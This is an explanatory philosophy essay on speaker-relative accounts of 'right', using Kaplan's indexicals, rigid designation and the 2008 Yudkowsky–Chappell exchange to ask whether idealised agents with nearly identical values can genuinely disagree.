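# Speaker-relative moral terms and disagreement between idealised agents with almost the same values

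## What does it mean for "right" to depend on who is reasoning?

Metaethics is the study of what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true. Some philosophers hold that the word "right" works a little like the word "here". Everyone uses "here" by the same rule, but the place it refers to depends on where the speaker is. On their view, "right" also follows one rule for everyone, and the speaker's own values determine what it refers to. This raises the question of whether people with almost the same values can disagree about what is right and, if so, what they are disagreeing about. A further question, from value theory (the study of what is good and how goods compare), is how much a small difference in values matters once people can shape very large outcomes.

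Ines and Tomas are idealised agents, hypothetical versions of people who know every relevant non-moral fact, reason without error and have finished reflecting on what to care about. They agree about nearly everything, but they disagree about which of two possible futures for a town is better. In the equal town, everyone lives modestly and about equally well. In the richer town, total welfare is slightly higher, but a few families live much worse than their neighbours. Ines ranks the equal town higher, and Tomas the richer one. If the choice were theirs, Ines would say that choosing the equal town is right, and Tomas would say that it is not.

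A moral realist, who believes in moral truths that do not depend on what anyone thinks, will say that at least one of Ines and Tomas is mistaken. If "right" refers to the same property no matter who speaks, they cannot both be correct. But neither has a false belief about the town or a gap in their argument, so the mistake would have to be of some other kind.

A moral disagreement is fundamental if it would remain after all factual ignorance and faulty reasoning were removed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) uses "radical" for a closely related kind, disagreement that would persist in the best circumstances human inquirers could hope to reach. Nobody knows how much real moral disagreement is like this, partly because philosophers don't agree on what counts as a shortcoming in moral thinking. Ines and Tomas are a hypothetical example, so their disagreement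 isn't evidence that such cases occur.

### Character and content

The concepts needed for the comparison with "here" come mostly from Kaplan's *Demonstratives* (1977). An indexical is a word such as "I", "now" or "here", whose rule of use stays fixed while its reference depends on who says it, where or when. Kaplan distinguishes two things that people conflate as "meaning". A word's character is its rule of use, which any competent speaker knows. Its content is what it contributes to what someone says on a particular occasion.

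Worsnip's *'Ought'-Contextualism Beyond the Parochial* illustrates the difference between character and content with two speakers. Sheldon, in Honolulu, says "it's hot here", and Ivan, in Moscow, says "it's cold here". Both use "here" with the same character, roughly that it refers to the speaker's location, but the contents differ because Sheldon is talking about Honolulu and Ivan about Moscow. "Here" is not ambiguous in the way "bat" is, because a learner needs only one rule for "here" but has to learn the two meanings of "bat", the animal and the piece of sports equipment, separately.

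Two people can therefore use the same words and make different claims. If one person says "I was insulted yesterday" and someone else says it the next day, their claims are different even if both are true, because one could have been true and the other false. Sometimes a speaker also has to change words to repeat a claim. In an example Kaplan borrows from the logician Gottlob Frege, a speaker who made a claim yesterday using the word "today" must now use "yesterday" to make the same claim again.

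### Speaker relativism

Speaker relativism is the view that "right" is an indexical and that the speaker's own moral standard fixes its reference. In its simplest form, the view is that the word refers to whatever that standard counts as right. The name comes from Dreier's *Internalism and speaker relativism* (1990), and some writers call the view indexical relativism.

Almost everyone can accept that context affects whether "ought" concerns etiquette or morality. As Worsnip points out, "You ought to pass the bread basket only to the right" is normally a remark about etiquette, though in an odd enough setting someone could mean it as a remark about morality. The controversial claim is that the content of a specifically moral "ought" also shifts, and that it follows the standards speakers happen to hold. Worsnip calls this kind of view "parochial", in contrast to an "aspirational" view on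 which context only selects among objectively correct standards.

Dreier argues for making "right" speaker-relative by appealing to internalism, the thesis that nobody can sincerely accept a moral judgment without having some motivating reason. If what "right" picks out depends on the speaker's own standard, and that standard is tied to what motivates the speaker, then the link to motivation follows from the meaning of the word. The argument is only as strong as internalism, because a philosopher who thinks a person could sincerely judge theft wrong and have no motivation to avoid it would deny that there is such a link to explain.

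On this view, a speaker's values determine which property "right" refers to, but that property need not involve the speaker. This distinguishes it from the cruder theory that "right" means "approved by me", on which moral claims report the speaker's attitudes. Dreier (2009), in *Relativism (and Expressivism) and the Problem of Disagreement*, describes Alastair, a committed utilitarian who says that imprisoning an innocent person is sometimes permissible. Alastair attributes to the imprisonment the property of being among the options that produce the most happiness, which is an ordinary natural property that contains no reference to him or his approval. Dreier compares him to a person who says that it rained yesterday. That person reports a fact about rain on a certain date, and only the way of stating it is indexical. Similarly, the property Ines has in mind when she calls a choice right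 gives more weight to equality than the one Tomas has in mind, but neither property includes a reference to the speaker.

Ordinary English provides some evidence against comparing "right" with "here". Crooked Timber's *Moral Subjectivism* (2003) imagines an exchange in which Brian says that murder is wrong and a Mr Bigot replies, "So is homosexuality." When someone replies this way to a sentence containing a familiar indexical, the word keeps the content the first speaker gave it. If Jack points at a building and says he lives there, and Jill answers that she does too, she has said that she lives where Jack pointed, even if she is pointing at the Ritz. By the same pattern, Mr Bigot would have said that homosexuality violates Brian's standard, and plainly he has not. A speaker relativist can reply that moral words are a special kind of indexical, but this gives up part of the view's appeal,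 which was that "right" would follow a pattern English already has.

### Idealised values

If the standard for "right" is whatever the speaker accepts at the moment, it becomes too hard to be morally mistaken. People could be wrong about the facts of a case, or about what their principles imply, but hardly ever about the principles themselves.

Evers examines a related difficulty in *Moral Contextualism and the Problem of Triviality*. Suppose John Stuart Mill, whose deepest moral commitment is utilitarianism, says "You ought to maximise happiness." If his own standard fixes the content of "ought", he has said that utilitarianism requires maximising happiness. That is trivial, since utilitarianism is the doctrine that one ought to maximise happiness, but the doctrine itself is not trivial.

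Idealisation helps with both problems. In *Dispositional theories of value*, Lewis (2009) proposes that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. He then asks, among other things, which conditions are ideal and who "we" are. A speaker relativist can answer that "we" refers to the speaker. A person's idealised values are those they would hold as an idealised agent, and these values set the standard, rather than the person's present opinions.

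The speaker can now be wrong about what is right. Suppose a juror calls a harsh sentence right because she believes that offenders deserve to suffer. Suppose also that she would give up this belief if she learned how she came by it and thought it through, and that nothing else she values supports the sentence. Then what she says today is false by her own standard, even if she feels sure of it.

Mill's case looks better too. Kaplan observes that a person can know the character of a word without recognising its content. For example, someone might use "here" on two occasions without realising that the place is the same. Mill could likewise know the rule for "ought" without knowing which standard his reflection would lead to. His sentence would then be informative to him, because in learning that it is true he would learn something about that standard. Evers argues instead that plausible versions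 of realism face the triviality problem just as much, so the problem gives nobody a reason to prefer them.

Anyone who appeals to ideal conditions needs to explain which changes in a person's values count as reflection and which count as damage, since pills, blows to the head and persuasive novels can all change what people value. Suppose that such an explanation exists and that Ines and Tomas both meet its conditions. Each then knows their own standard perfectly, and according to speaker relativism neither has made a mistake.

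### What a change of desires would leave alone

Suppose a pill would make Tomas enjoy cruelty so much that no amount of reflection could stop him enjoying it. Taking the pill surely wouldn't make cruelty right, but speaker relativism seems at first to imply that it would.

The solution is to treat "right" as a rigid designator, a term that refers to the same thing in every possible situation we describe with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rigid Designators* explains the idea with the planet Venus, which ancient observers named Hesperus when they saw it in the evening. Venus is the brightest object in the evening sky apart from the moon, but if cosmic dust had dimmed it, the phrase "the brightest non-lunar object in the evening sky" might have referred to Mars. When we describe that situation, we still use "Hesperus" to mean Venus, whatever names the people in it might have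 used.

Kaplan finds the same behaviour in indexicals. Suppose someone says, "It will soon be the case that all that is now beautiful is faded." To check the prediction we look at a later time, but "now" still refers to the time of speaking. Kaplan therefore distinguishes the context in which a person speaks from the circumstances the person is speaking about. The context determines the referent, which stays the same whatever circumstances are under discussion.

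The same applies to the pill. When Tomas says today, "If I took it, cruelty would still be wrong," today's context supplies his standard, and he applies it to the situation in which he has taken the pill. That standard condemns cruelty there, so what he says is true. Afterwards he could also speak truly in saying "cruelty is right," but "right" would then have a different content. The change in his desires would give the word a new use without changing what he refers to with it now.

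The standard stays fixed, but which acts meet it can vary with the situation. A lie may be wrong in one situation and right in another where it saves a life.

Kaplan's sentence "I am here now" is true whenever someone says it, but it is not a necessary truth, because the speaker could have been somewhere else. If "right" is a rigid indexical, the same holds for "what is right is what I would endorse on full reflection". Any speaker who says this speaks truly, but if the speaker had had other values, what is right would still have been the same. If Tomas is asked why cruelty is wrong, the correct answer concerns the victim's suffering, not Tomas. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's version of the view relies on this kind of fixity.

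Rigidity is an extra assumption, though. Most philosophers since Kaplan have treated indexicals as rigid, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some uses seem not to be, and that the idea fits names more easily than general terms such as "red". "Right" is a general term. Even if "right" is rigid, Ines and Tomas may still refer to different standards, because rigidity only fixes what one person's use of the word refers to across imagined situations.

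### Values that mention their owner

People's values can also differ in a way that has nothing to do with the meaning of "right". Suppose Vera and Otto are egoists, and each cares only about what they would call "my own welfare". Their aunt has left a house without saying who should get it. Vera wants the house to go to her and Otto wants it to go to him, even though they would state their values in exactly the same words.

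The indexical here is "my", and it is part of the description of what Vera and Otto value. It would be there even if "right" were not an indexical. A realist could hold that each person objectively ought to pursue their own welfare. "Right" would then have the same content for every speaker, and Vera and Otto could agree on every moral claim while fighting over the house. Neither Ines nor Tomas has values that mention Ines or Tomas, but if speaker relativism is true, they may still refer to different things by "right".

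Most people's values combine general principles with special concern for particular people. A parent may care about fairness in general and also care more about her own children than about anyone else's. When comparing two such people, it is safer to ask which outcomes each prefers, with everyone involved identified by name, than to compare the phrases they would use. By that measure, Vera and Otto have very different values.

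### Three ways to have almost the same values

Economists and decision theorists represent a person's preferences with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the person prefers. The numbers also reflect preferences over gambles, which is how they measure strength of preference. If Ines is indifferent between a weekend at home and a coin toss between a trip to the sea and a weekend at work, then the weekend at home gets a number halfway between the other two.

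The zero and the unit of that scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. So comparing one person's numbers with another's is meaningless until someone has chosen a common scale for both. Not every real person has preferences orderly enough for such a function to represent them. An idealised agent presumably does, though that too is an assumption.

"Almost the same values" has at least three meanings. The first is that two value systems are close in description, so their specifications differ only by a small change. For example, one founder might write that a charity's purpose is "to relieve the suffering of all people", and another might write "to relieve the suffering of all animals". These purposes differ by one word, but the two charities might spend their money on entirely different things.

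Two value systems agree on familiar cases when they give the same verdicts on the choices people have faced so far. For example, two friends have lent each other money and kept each other's secrets for twenty years without quarrelling over what they owed. One thinks promises bind because breaking them hurts people, while the other thinks a promise binds simply because someone made it. Neither has yet had to decide whether to keep a promise to a person who has died, when nobody alive would know or care.

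The most demanding of the three relations is uniform closeness. Two value systems are uniformly close when, on a common scale, they assign nearly equal value to every possible outcome, including those nobody has met or imagined. For example, two judges at a baking competition might give marks that would never differ by more than half a point out of a hundred, for any cake that anyone could bake. Only this relation limits how badly either party could fare if the other made the choices. It does not guarantee the same ranking, because the judges can put different cakes first when two are nearly tied. Similarly, Ines and Tomas could be uniformly close and still rank the two towns differently, provided that each of them values the towns almost equally.

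## Why does this seem to rule out disagreement between idealised agents?

Ines says that choosing the equal town is right, and Tomas says that it isn't. If speaker relativism is true, there is a short argument that they are not contradicting each other, even though they sound as if they are.

1. A speaker who calls a choice right attributes a property to it, and the speaker's idealised values determine which property that is.
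2. Ines and Tomas have different idealised values, so they attribute different properties when they use the word. Choosing the equal town has the property that goes with her values and lacks the one that goes with his.
3. Both are idealised agents, so each knows what their own values imply about the choice.
4. Ines therefore speaks truly when she calls the choice right, and Tomas speaks truly when he says that it is not right.
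5. The property that Ines says the choice has is not the property that Tomas says it lacks, so neither of them denies what the other says.

If the argument works, neither agent believes a claim about what is right that the other rejects. Similarly, if Sheldon in Honolulu says "it's hot here" and Ivan in Moscow says "it's cold here", they aren't disagreeing about the weather.

Most of the argument would hold even if Ines and Tomas were tired and badly informed, because their reflective values would still give the word a different referent for each of them. Step 3 matters because ordinary people usually have something else to argue about. They may have different beliefs about how poor the worst-off families would be, or one of them may have misjudged what their own principles imply, and the quarrel may really be about that. Ines and Tomas have no such mistakes left to find.

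The argument also seems to rule out agreement. Both agents say that cruelty is wrong, and both speak truly, but by step 1 they are making different claims. The argument doesn't depend on how much their values differ. It is a further question whether a tiny difference in values is enough to make two people mean different things by "wrong".

### Rightness as a computation

Yudkowsky and the philosopher Richard Chappell argued about this problem in August 2008. Yudkowsky had just set out his account of morality in *The Meaning of Right* (2008), where he asked what would remain if we replaced the word "right" with whatever it stands for.

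Yudkowsky begins with an imaginary machine that does nothing but save children. It searches forward from the actions it could take and backward from the outcomes in which a child lives, and it has a plan when the two searches meet. The machine's equivalent of "should" stands for "leads to the child living". Yudkowsky thinks a human's "should" stands for something far larger, which covers whether everyone survived, whether people are happy, whether they control their own lives, and much else. He calls this a computation. It includes the arguments that would change the person's mind if they heard them, so the values a person has today only approximate its results. Nobody could write out their own computation in full, partly because of its size and partly because people don't know what is in it.

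A computation can have a correct answer even if the person using it doesn't understand it. Yudkowsky imagines someone whose brain automatically labels every group of objects by the remainder when its size is divided by five. Without knowing any arithmetic, this person would see that a group of 17 things has something in common with a group of two. They would be wrong to think that the common feature was an extra physical property, like electric charge, but it would still be true that a group of 17 has it and a group of 18 doesn't. Yudkowsky thinks moral judgments can be true in the same way.

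He also insists that "right" takes only one input, and he compares it with "sexy". We could treat "sexy" as needing two inputs, a person with certain tastes and somebody for that person to admire. Or we could build one particular set of tastes into the word, so that it needs only the second. Yudkowsky treats "right" in this second way. As he uses the word, what is right depends on whether the child lived and whether anyone else died, and never on what anybody currently wants. He therefore says about a pill for murder what Tomas said about the pill for cruelty.

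*The Meaning of Right* also says that when two people argue about what is right, each offers an approximation of what they would come to believe if they knew all the empirical facts and had a million years to think. Yudkowsky adds that those final beliefs might or might not be much closer together than their present ones. On this account, moral arguments make sense because people don't yet know what they would conclude after such reflection.

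### Bob, Sally and abortion

In Chappell's objection, Bob says "abortion is wrong," Sally says "no it isn't," and they are plainly disagreeing. But on Yudkowsky's account, Bob's claim is true if and only if abortion violates the norms of Bob's own morality, which Chappell writes as "morality_Bob". Suppose abortion does violate those norms. Sally has no reason to doubt this, so it's hard to see what she could be denying. Chappell concluded that Yudkowsky was analysing something other than morality.

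Yudkowsky replied that we can't simply suppose that Bob's morality prohibits abortion, because Bob might be wrong about this. He thought Chappell had pictured Bob's morality as a list of verdicts that Bob could read off at any time. Yudkowsky had in mind something more like a short set of instructions with a very long output. He mentioned one example of a Turing machine, a simple idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. This machine has only six states and two symbols, but it writes about 4.6 × 10^1439 ones before it stops.

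Bob could misjudge the output of his own morality in several ways. He might have false beliefs about what a fetus is aware of, or he might have decided what counts as a person while he was confused about consciousness. He might think that God settles what is right and has forbidden abortion in the Bible, which Yudkowsky regards as a mistake about what morality is. Most interestingly, Bob might have decided that his Christian upbringing should no longer influence him, but not notice that it still does. His verdict on abortion would then come from something he no longer accepts as a reason.

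According to Yudkowsky, two people can disagree only if they are referring to the same thing and one of them could be wrong about it. He thought Chappell had ruled out error and had then, unsurprisingly, concluded that disagreement was impossible.

But making room for error meets only one of the two requirements. Suppose two neighbours each misread the thermometer outside their own house. Both are wrong, but they don't disagree, because they are reading different thermometers. Likewise, Bob could be wrong about Bob's morality and Sally about Sally's without the two disagreeing. Yudkowsky also needs to say why Bob and Sally would be referring to the same thing.

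He does this with an imaginary conversation between Bob and Sally, who are, as he admits, unrealistically sophisticated. Bob believes that most humans could be persuaded that abortion is wrong. Sally believes that most would agree with her if they knew what she knows and had heard the same arguments. Bob infers that they have a real moral disagreement, since each thinks that they share a moral frame of reference and yet their answers differ. Sally points out that this doesn't follow, because neither of them can inspect their own frame of reference by introspection, so they could be wrong in thinking that they mean the same thing by "right".

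Bob is happy to treat the question as a shared one if their meanings match "up to the third decimal place", or match in the respects that ought to produce similar answers about abortion. Sally agrees to do the same until someone shows otherwise. They conclude that they disagree and that at least one of them is mistaken. But Bob allows that their frames of reference might differ in a way that no argument could resolve. In that case, they would both be wrong to think that they meant the same thing, and so wrong to think that they disagreed.

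On Yudkowsky's view, then, two people can be wrong about whether they are disagreeing. Whether they disagree depends on what their values would look like after reflection, so neither a heated argument nor a shared vocabulary can settle it. Bob's remark about the third decimal place makes the requirement less strict, but it doesn't obviously help Ines and Tomas, because he is relying on a match that ought to produce similar answers on the issue being discussed. Ines and Tomas's values match almost everywhere but produce different answers on exactly the issue they are discussing.

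### When no ignorance is left

The reply accounts for much moral disagreement. If Bob and Sally's values would converge after reflection, they are contradicting each other now, and at least one of them has something to learn. The reply also explains why they should argue, since each may know a fact or an argument that is relevant by the other's moral standards.

But idealisation removes every source of error on Yudkowsky's list. An idealised Bob would know what a fetus is aware of, would not be confused about consciousness and would notice when his upbringing was interfering with his judgment. Chappell made a similar point in the comments beneath the reply. He was imagining a case in which Bob's moral commitments were not in dispute, without denying that such commitments could be disputed in other cases. He thought that Bob and Sally could disagree even then, and even if one or both of them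 were impervious to rational argument. If Yudkowsky's theory ruled this out, he considered that at least a significant drawback.

Yudkowsky's reply considers this possibility and accepts the consequence. One mind's morality could prohibit abortion while another's allowed it. The two minds might believe that they disagreed, but they would be wrong, because different algorithms would be directing them. He gives the example of two imaginary machines, a paperclip maximiser, which acts only to increase the number of paperclips, and a pencil maximiser, which does the same for pencils. The machines do different things, but in his view they do not disagree about anything. If we set aside every particular criterion for what should be done, no pure "should" remains for them to argue over.

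Yudkowsky therefore agrees with the numbered argument's conclusion about idealised agents whose values differ. He disagrees with Chappell about how much this matters. He thinks "We have nothing to argue about, we are only different optimization processes" would be an extreme thing to say about another human being, and he would reserve it for paperclip maximisers. He suggests that even a psychopath shares a moral frame of reference with other people if he would choose, when fully informed, to take a pill that made him care about them.

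That is a prediction about human beings, which Yudkowsky supports with claims about our common psychology and, in the comments, a thought experiment about Archimedes. If it is true, there may be few people like Ines and Tomas, or none, but that doesn't settle what we should say about them if they exist. If disagreement requires a single referent, and any difference in idealised values means two referents, then Ines and Tomas can't disagree about what is right, and neither can the two machines. The comparison is uncomfortable because the machines have no goals in common, while Ines and Tomas would make the same choice almost every time.

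Idealised agents can't even make the mistake that Bob describes, of wrongly believing that they disagree. Bob and Sally could make it because neither could see the whole of their own values, let alone the other's. But what a person means by a word is a non-moral fact, and idealised agents know the relevant non-moral facts. Ines would know what Tomas means by "right" and would agree that his sentence is true, though she would still prefer the equal town.

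Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *By Which It May Be Judged* (2012), using the example of a dispute over the fair way to divide a pie. One person may have drawn a conclusion that doesn't follow from their starting principles. Someone may have false beliefs about the world, such as that there are two pies, or that a person called Zaire has no experiences and so doesn't matter morally. Or the people may attach different functions to the word "fair", in which case, Yudkowsky says, they are not disagreeing about anything they have in common and are "just different people wanting different things". Idealised agents reason correctly and know the relevant facts, so if they still give different answers about what is fair, they must attach different functions to the word.

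### Two people whom no information would move

In later comments, Chappell restated the theory in terms from philosophy of language. He took Yudkowsky to be using "right" as a rigid designator for a particular set of terminal values, meaning things that are valuable for their own sake. The speaker's values, suitably idealised, determine which set that is.

The restatement separates two claims. One is that "right" means, roughly, "promotes X, Y and Z", where these are goods such as happiness and freedom. The other is that "right" has this meaning because the speaker desires X, Y and Z. Chappell thought this was better than the simple theory that moral claims are about the speaker's desires, but he thought it faced the same difficulty. If he had a serial killer's desires, he could truly say "murder is right", like Tomas praising cruelty after the pill. He and this murderous counterpart would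 not be disagreeing, because they would mean different things by "right".

Chappell changed the example to show what is wrong with that. Bob is now opposed to abortion and Jane is in favour of it, and no further information would change either of their minds. Chappell says that they disagree. In his view, it is part of our concept of morality that two people can share the concept and still differ permanently about what falls under it, because each is trying to match a standard outside themselves. He accepts that Yudkowsky can allow for a disagreement in attitude, which is a clash between what they want, but objects that the theory leaves no room for a fundamental disagreement in moral judgment.

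Another commenter objected that Chappell had left out the computation. Nobody knows everything their morality implies, the commenter argued, so there is plenty of room for error and disagreement. Chappell replied that this made the theory better in degree but not in kind. Disagreeing about what your values imply is like disagreeing about the best means to an end you share. Logically omniscient agents, who see everything that follows from what they know, can't disagree in this way, and idealised agents seem to be in the same position.

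Chappell's second objection is that the theory makes people infallible about the wrong thing. A person may not know what their fundamental values are, but if those values fix what "right" means, they can know without any investigation that the values are right. Chappell thinks we can sensibly doubt this, and he appeals to G. E. Moore's open question argument. For any natural property, such as being what I would favour after ideal reflection, it seems to make sense to say that an action has that property and then ask whether it is good.

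Yudkowsky had already answered Moore in *The Meaning of Right*. He compares asking why happiness is good to asking why 4 = 4, rather than why 2 + 2 = 4. The big function and the person's sense of rightness are the same thing under two descriptions, so there is hardly anything to explain. This might explain how the question feels to someone asking about happiness. It is less convincing for someone who wonders whether even their fully considered values might be bad, since that doubt doesn't feel much like doubting that 4 = 4.

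Chappell's two objections are closely connected. By Yudkowsky's own test, people can disagree about something only if it is possible to be wrong about it. So if Tomas can't be wrong in thinking that his fundamental values are right, Ines can't disagree with him about that.

This is evidence against the theory only if Bob and Jane really disagree. In 2008 Yudkowsky complained that Chappell was treating moral disagreement as an irrefutable premise, when it was at most an apparent fact that a theory should try to explain. A commenter in the later discussion asked how a disagreement that nobody could ever resolve differs from two people talking past each other. The question is fair, because nothing Bob and Jane say or do would reveal the difference.

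Chappell's answer depends on a standard independent of both agents. He wrote in 2008 that morality essentially involves standards shared by all fully reasonable agents. A commenter called Carl asked him to consider a superintelligent pencil maximiser that understood human ethics and philosophy better than any human. If Chappell called it unreasonable because it cared only about pencils, he would seem to have moved the problem from "right" to "reasonable", which would now mean "reasonable by Chappell's standards".

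Chappell replied that he was not defining "reasonable" by his own norms, which he probably fell short of. He took reasonableness as basic and said explanations had to stop somewhere. He also pointed out that we already criticise beliefs in this way. An agent could update its beliefs consistently and pursue its goals efficiently, but start out expecting every past pattern to reverse. We would call that agent unreasonable even though it was perfectly consistent.

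This gives the realist some support, since it suggests that being reasonable involves more than being consistent. But the comparison is limited, because an agent that expects past patterns to reverse will be wrong about tomorrow's sunrise, which anyone can check, while the pencil maximiser need not make any false predictions. A person could therefore accept that some starting beliefs are unreasonable and still deny that any starting desires are.

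Chappell recognised an alternative to both his own view and speaker relativism. He told people who didn't believe in an outside standard to become error theorists, who hold that moral claims are meant to describe facts of a kind that doesn't exist. An error theorist and Yudkowsky could agree about everything the universe contains but disagree about whether the word "right", as people use it, refers to any of it.

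### Does rigidity give two speakers one referent?

Treating "right" as a rigid designator doesn't by itself remove the problem. It keeps Yudkowsky's morality the same when he imagines having different desires, but it doesn't follow that "right" invokes the same standard when someone else is speaking. The table shows which standard "right" invokes, depending on the speaker and the situation they are speaking about. The pill is the one that would make Tomas enjoy cruelty.

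| Who is speaking | About a world where Tomas never takes the pill | About a world where Tomas takes the pill |
|---|---|---|
| Ines | Ines's standard | Ines's standard |
| Tomas, before the pill | Tomas's present standard | Tomas's present standard |
| Tomas, after the pill | A standard that approves of cruelty | A standard that approves of cruelty |

Rigidity guarantees that the standard stays the same along a row. But Ines and Tomas would contradict each other only if it stayed the same down a column, and rigidity has no bearing on that.

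Names work the same way. Suppose two families each have a dog called Rex. When either family talks about what Rex would have been like with a different owner, they mean their own dog, so each family uses the name rigidly. But if one family says Rex is asleep and the other says he isn't, they don't contradict each other, because they are talking about different dogs.

Rigidity makes the separation between Ines and Tomas even harder to overcome. Ines can say, "Even if I had Tomas's values, it would be right to choose the equal town." Tomas can say, "Even if I had Ines's values, it wouldn't be right." Both statements are true, but they show only that what each speaker means doesn't depend on the other's values.

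One reading of Yudkowsky would give Ines and Tomas the same referent. A comment on *An attempt in layman's language to explain the metaethics* describes the theory using a function whose input is a kind of creature. For humans, the function gives morality. For Yudkowsky's imaginary Pebblesorters, who care about whether the number of pebbles in a heap is prime, it gives primality. According to the comment, morality isn't subjective even if Alice, a human, has values that differ from the function's output for humans. On this reading, Ines and Tomas would both be referring to that output, and at least one of them would be wrong about the towns.

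This reading restores the disagreement, but does so by rejecting step 1, since a speaker's own idealised values no longer fix what the speaker means. Tomas could finish reflecting, make no errors by his own standards and still be wrong about what is right. The reading also weakens the link between moral judgment and motivation that Dreier used to support speaker relativism. Tomas might well ask why he should care about a standard he would not endorse even after thinking about it for as long as he liked. And if the idealised values of different humans differ, a defender of this reading has to explain how they combine into a single human function.

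Yudkowsky's wording gives some support to each reading. He often writes as though human beings share one morality. But when he tells the reader that the function he has in mind also labels things right in the reader's brain, he says that it "happens to be" the same one. That suggests the match is a fact about how similar people are. If it is only that, the meaning of "right" doesn't guarantee that two speakers refer to the same thing, and Ines and Tomas don't.

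### Is the view a form of relativism?

Yudkowsky says that his theory isn't relativist. One critic argued that it was, simply because it referred explicitly to particular agents, namely humans. According to the critic, the theory's answer to why we should do what we prefer, instead of what some other creatures prefer, was that we prefer it. Yudkowsky agreed that such a theory would be relativist but denied that it was his. Asked why we should save children, he would answer that children should live and be happy and have fun. That answer doesn't mention humans, and it isn't a fact about humans just because humans find it compelling.

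Several readers remained unconvinced. One said he completely understood the point about rigidity, including that changing human beings would not change what is right, and that this was not the mistake he was making. Another thought people were playing word games to avoid calling themselves subjectivists. A third thought Yudkowsky's position worked just like the denial of moral realism when compared with a strong form of moral realism, on which all or nearly all beings would agree about how the universe ought to be if they had enough computing power and scientific knowledge.

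Much of the dispute comes from confusing the content of a moral claim with what gives the claim its meaning. Yudkowsky is talking about content, and he is right that "children should live" is not a claim about anybody's preferences. His critics are explaining how the word "should" came to have its meaning, and their explanation involves the people who use it. Dreier's theory has both features, as the example of Alastair showed, and Dreier still calls it speaker relativism. If each person's idealised values fix what that person means by "right", Yudkowsky's theory is also relativist in Dreier's sense. If one function fixes the meaning for all humans, the theory is not relativist about human speakers, though humans and Pebblesorters would still be talking about different things.

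Yudkowsky is entitled to say that the equal town is simply right, without adding "for me", if his values support that on reflection. Ines is entitled to say the same, and Tomas to say that it is not right. But leaving out "for me" doesn't make the three of them talk about the same thing.

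## If idealised agents mean different things by "right", what could they still disagree about?

Ines and Tomas each know what the other means by "right", and each accepts that the other speaks truly, but they still want different towns. Several philosophers think that moral disagreement is often a conflict of this kind, between what people want. On their view, the argument that idealised agents can't disagree rests on the false assumption that people who disagree must contradict each other. Others give up speaker-relative meaning and try to explain disagreement with a different account of moral language.

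Two cases help test these proposals. In the first, the egoists Vera and Otto quarrel because each wants their aunt's house. They may agree on every moral question, so conflicting preferences are not enough for a moral disagreement. The second case varies the choice between the towns. Suppose a flood ruins the site of the richer town, and the only alternative to the equal town is now a plan that would leave everyone poor. Ines and Tomas both choose the equal town, so they don't disagree about what to do. But she still gives more weight to equality than he does, and it's natural to think that they still disagree about something.

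### Wanting incompatible things

The American philosopher Charles Stevenson distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. Dreier repeats his example of two friends, one of whom suggests going to the cinema tonight while the other wants to go to the symphony. Neither needs to have a false belief about the film or the concert. They disagree because they want to spend the evening together and can't go to both.

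Stevenson developed the idea of disagreement in attitude as part of his theory that "This is good" means roughly "I approve of this; do so as well." But speaker relativists can use it too. Ines wants the equal town, Tomas wants the richer one, and only one of them will exist. More information won't remove the conflict, because they already have all the information. So idealised agents can disagree in attitude without either being mistaken.

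Stevenson added that at least one of the two people must have a motive for changing the other's attitude or calling it into question. Finlay (2014), in *The Pragmatics of Normative Disagreement*, rejects this condition because people seem able to disagree without wanting to change anyone's mind. Ines knows that no argument will move Tomas, and she might be content to outvote him. It would be odd to conclude that these idealised agents had therefore stopped disagreeing.

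Vera and Otto also disagree in attitude, since the house can't go to both of them. So preferences can clash without a moral disagreement, and Dreier gives an example of the reverse. Two people have headaches, and there is one dose of painkiller left. One thinks that people ought to put up with pain, and the other thinks that people ought to take properly tested drugs. They disagree about how to live, but their wishes are compatible because only one of them will take the drug. They would compete for the dose only if they agreed that everyone ought to try to get it.

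Dreier concludes that a practical clash reliably indicates disagreement only when the norms are agent-neutral, meaning they give everyone the same aims. Ines's and Tomas's values are agent-neutral, since neither set refers to its owner, so their clash is a good sign that they disagree. But the painkiller case shows that disagreement can't simply consist in such a clash.

### Preferences voiced through "ought"

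A speaker relativist also has to explain why two consistent claims sound like a contradiction. According to *Metaethical Contextualism Defended* (Björnsson and Finlay, 2010), people who make moral claims usually both state what follows from a certain standard and express a preference.

Their example is Huckleberry Finn, who believes that he ought to tell on Jim, a man escaping from slavery. Suppose Huck's moral standard requires this and ours forbids it. Then his belief is true, and so is our belief that he ought not to tell. But part of subscribing to a moral standard is preferring that people conform to it, so Huck's belief commits him to favouring the betrayal and ours commits us to opposing it. These attitudes conflict even though the beliefs are consistent.

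Finlay gives a similar example. Frank is felling a tree onto his neighbour's house in revenge for the poisoning of his dog. Dora tells him that he ought to stop, and he replies that he ought to do it. On Finlay's theory, to say that someone ought to do something is roughly to say that doing it makes a certain end more likely than any alternative would. Dora has in mind sparing the house, and Frank has in mind revenge. Both speak truly, but they express conflicting preferences about whether he carries on.

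Finlay defends calling this a disagreement even though neither person has denied what the other said. His example doesn't involve conflicting values. A kidnapper forces Angie to choose one of two six-chambered revolvers and fire it once at her own head. The left-hand gun has one round and the right-hand gun has three, so Angie concludes that she ought to use the left. Bertie, a fellow captive, knows that five people have already fired the left-hand gun and survived, and that nobody has spun the cylinder between shots. Its next shot will be fatal, so he whispers that she ought to use the right.

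On Finlay's account, Angie claimed only that her choice is the best one given what she knows, and Bertie can accept that. He still clearly disagrees with her, because he wants her to pick up the other gun. Someone might object that Angie meant the best choice given any information that could reach her in time, in which case Bertie does contradict her. Finlay replies that a distant eavesdropper with Bertie's information but no way to reach her would disagree with her too.

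The account has more trouble with the word "false". People don't just oppose Huck's plan; they say that his belief is false, although on this theory it's true. Björnsson and Finlay point out that we sometimes assess a claim other than the one a speaker made. If someone says "I was told that Sally stole the money," a listener can answer "Yes, that's true, she did." They suggest that when we call Huck's belief false, we are similarly assessing what his sentence would mean by our standard, because that is what matters to us.

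In *Contextualism, Moral Disagreement, and Proposition Clouds*, Suikkanen objects that this doesn't work for every phrase. A listener who says "What you just said is false" can only be denying that anyone told the speaker that Sally stole the money, not that she stole it. But people also use this phrase in moral arguments, and Suikkanen sees no reason, apart from a wish to rescue the theory, to think that it works differently there.

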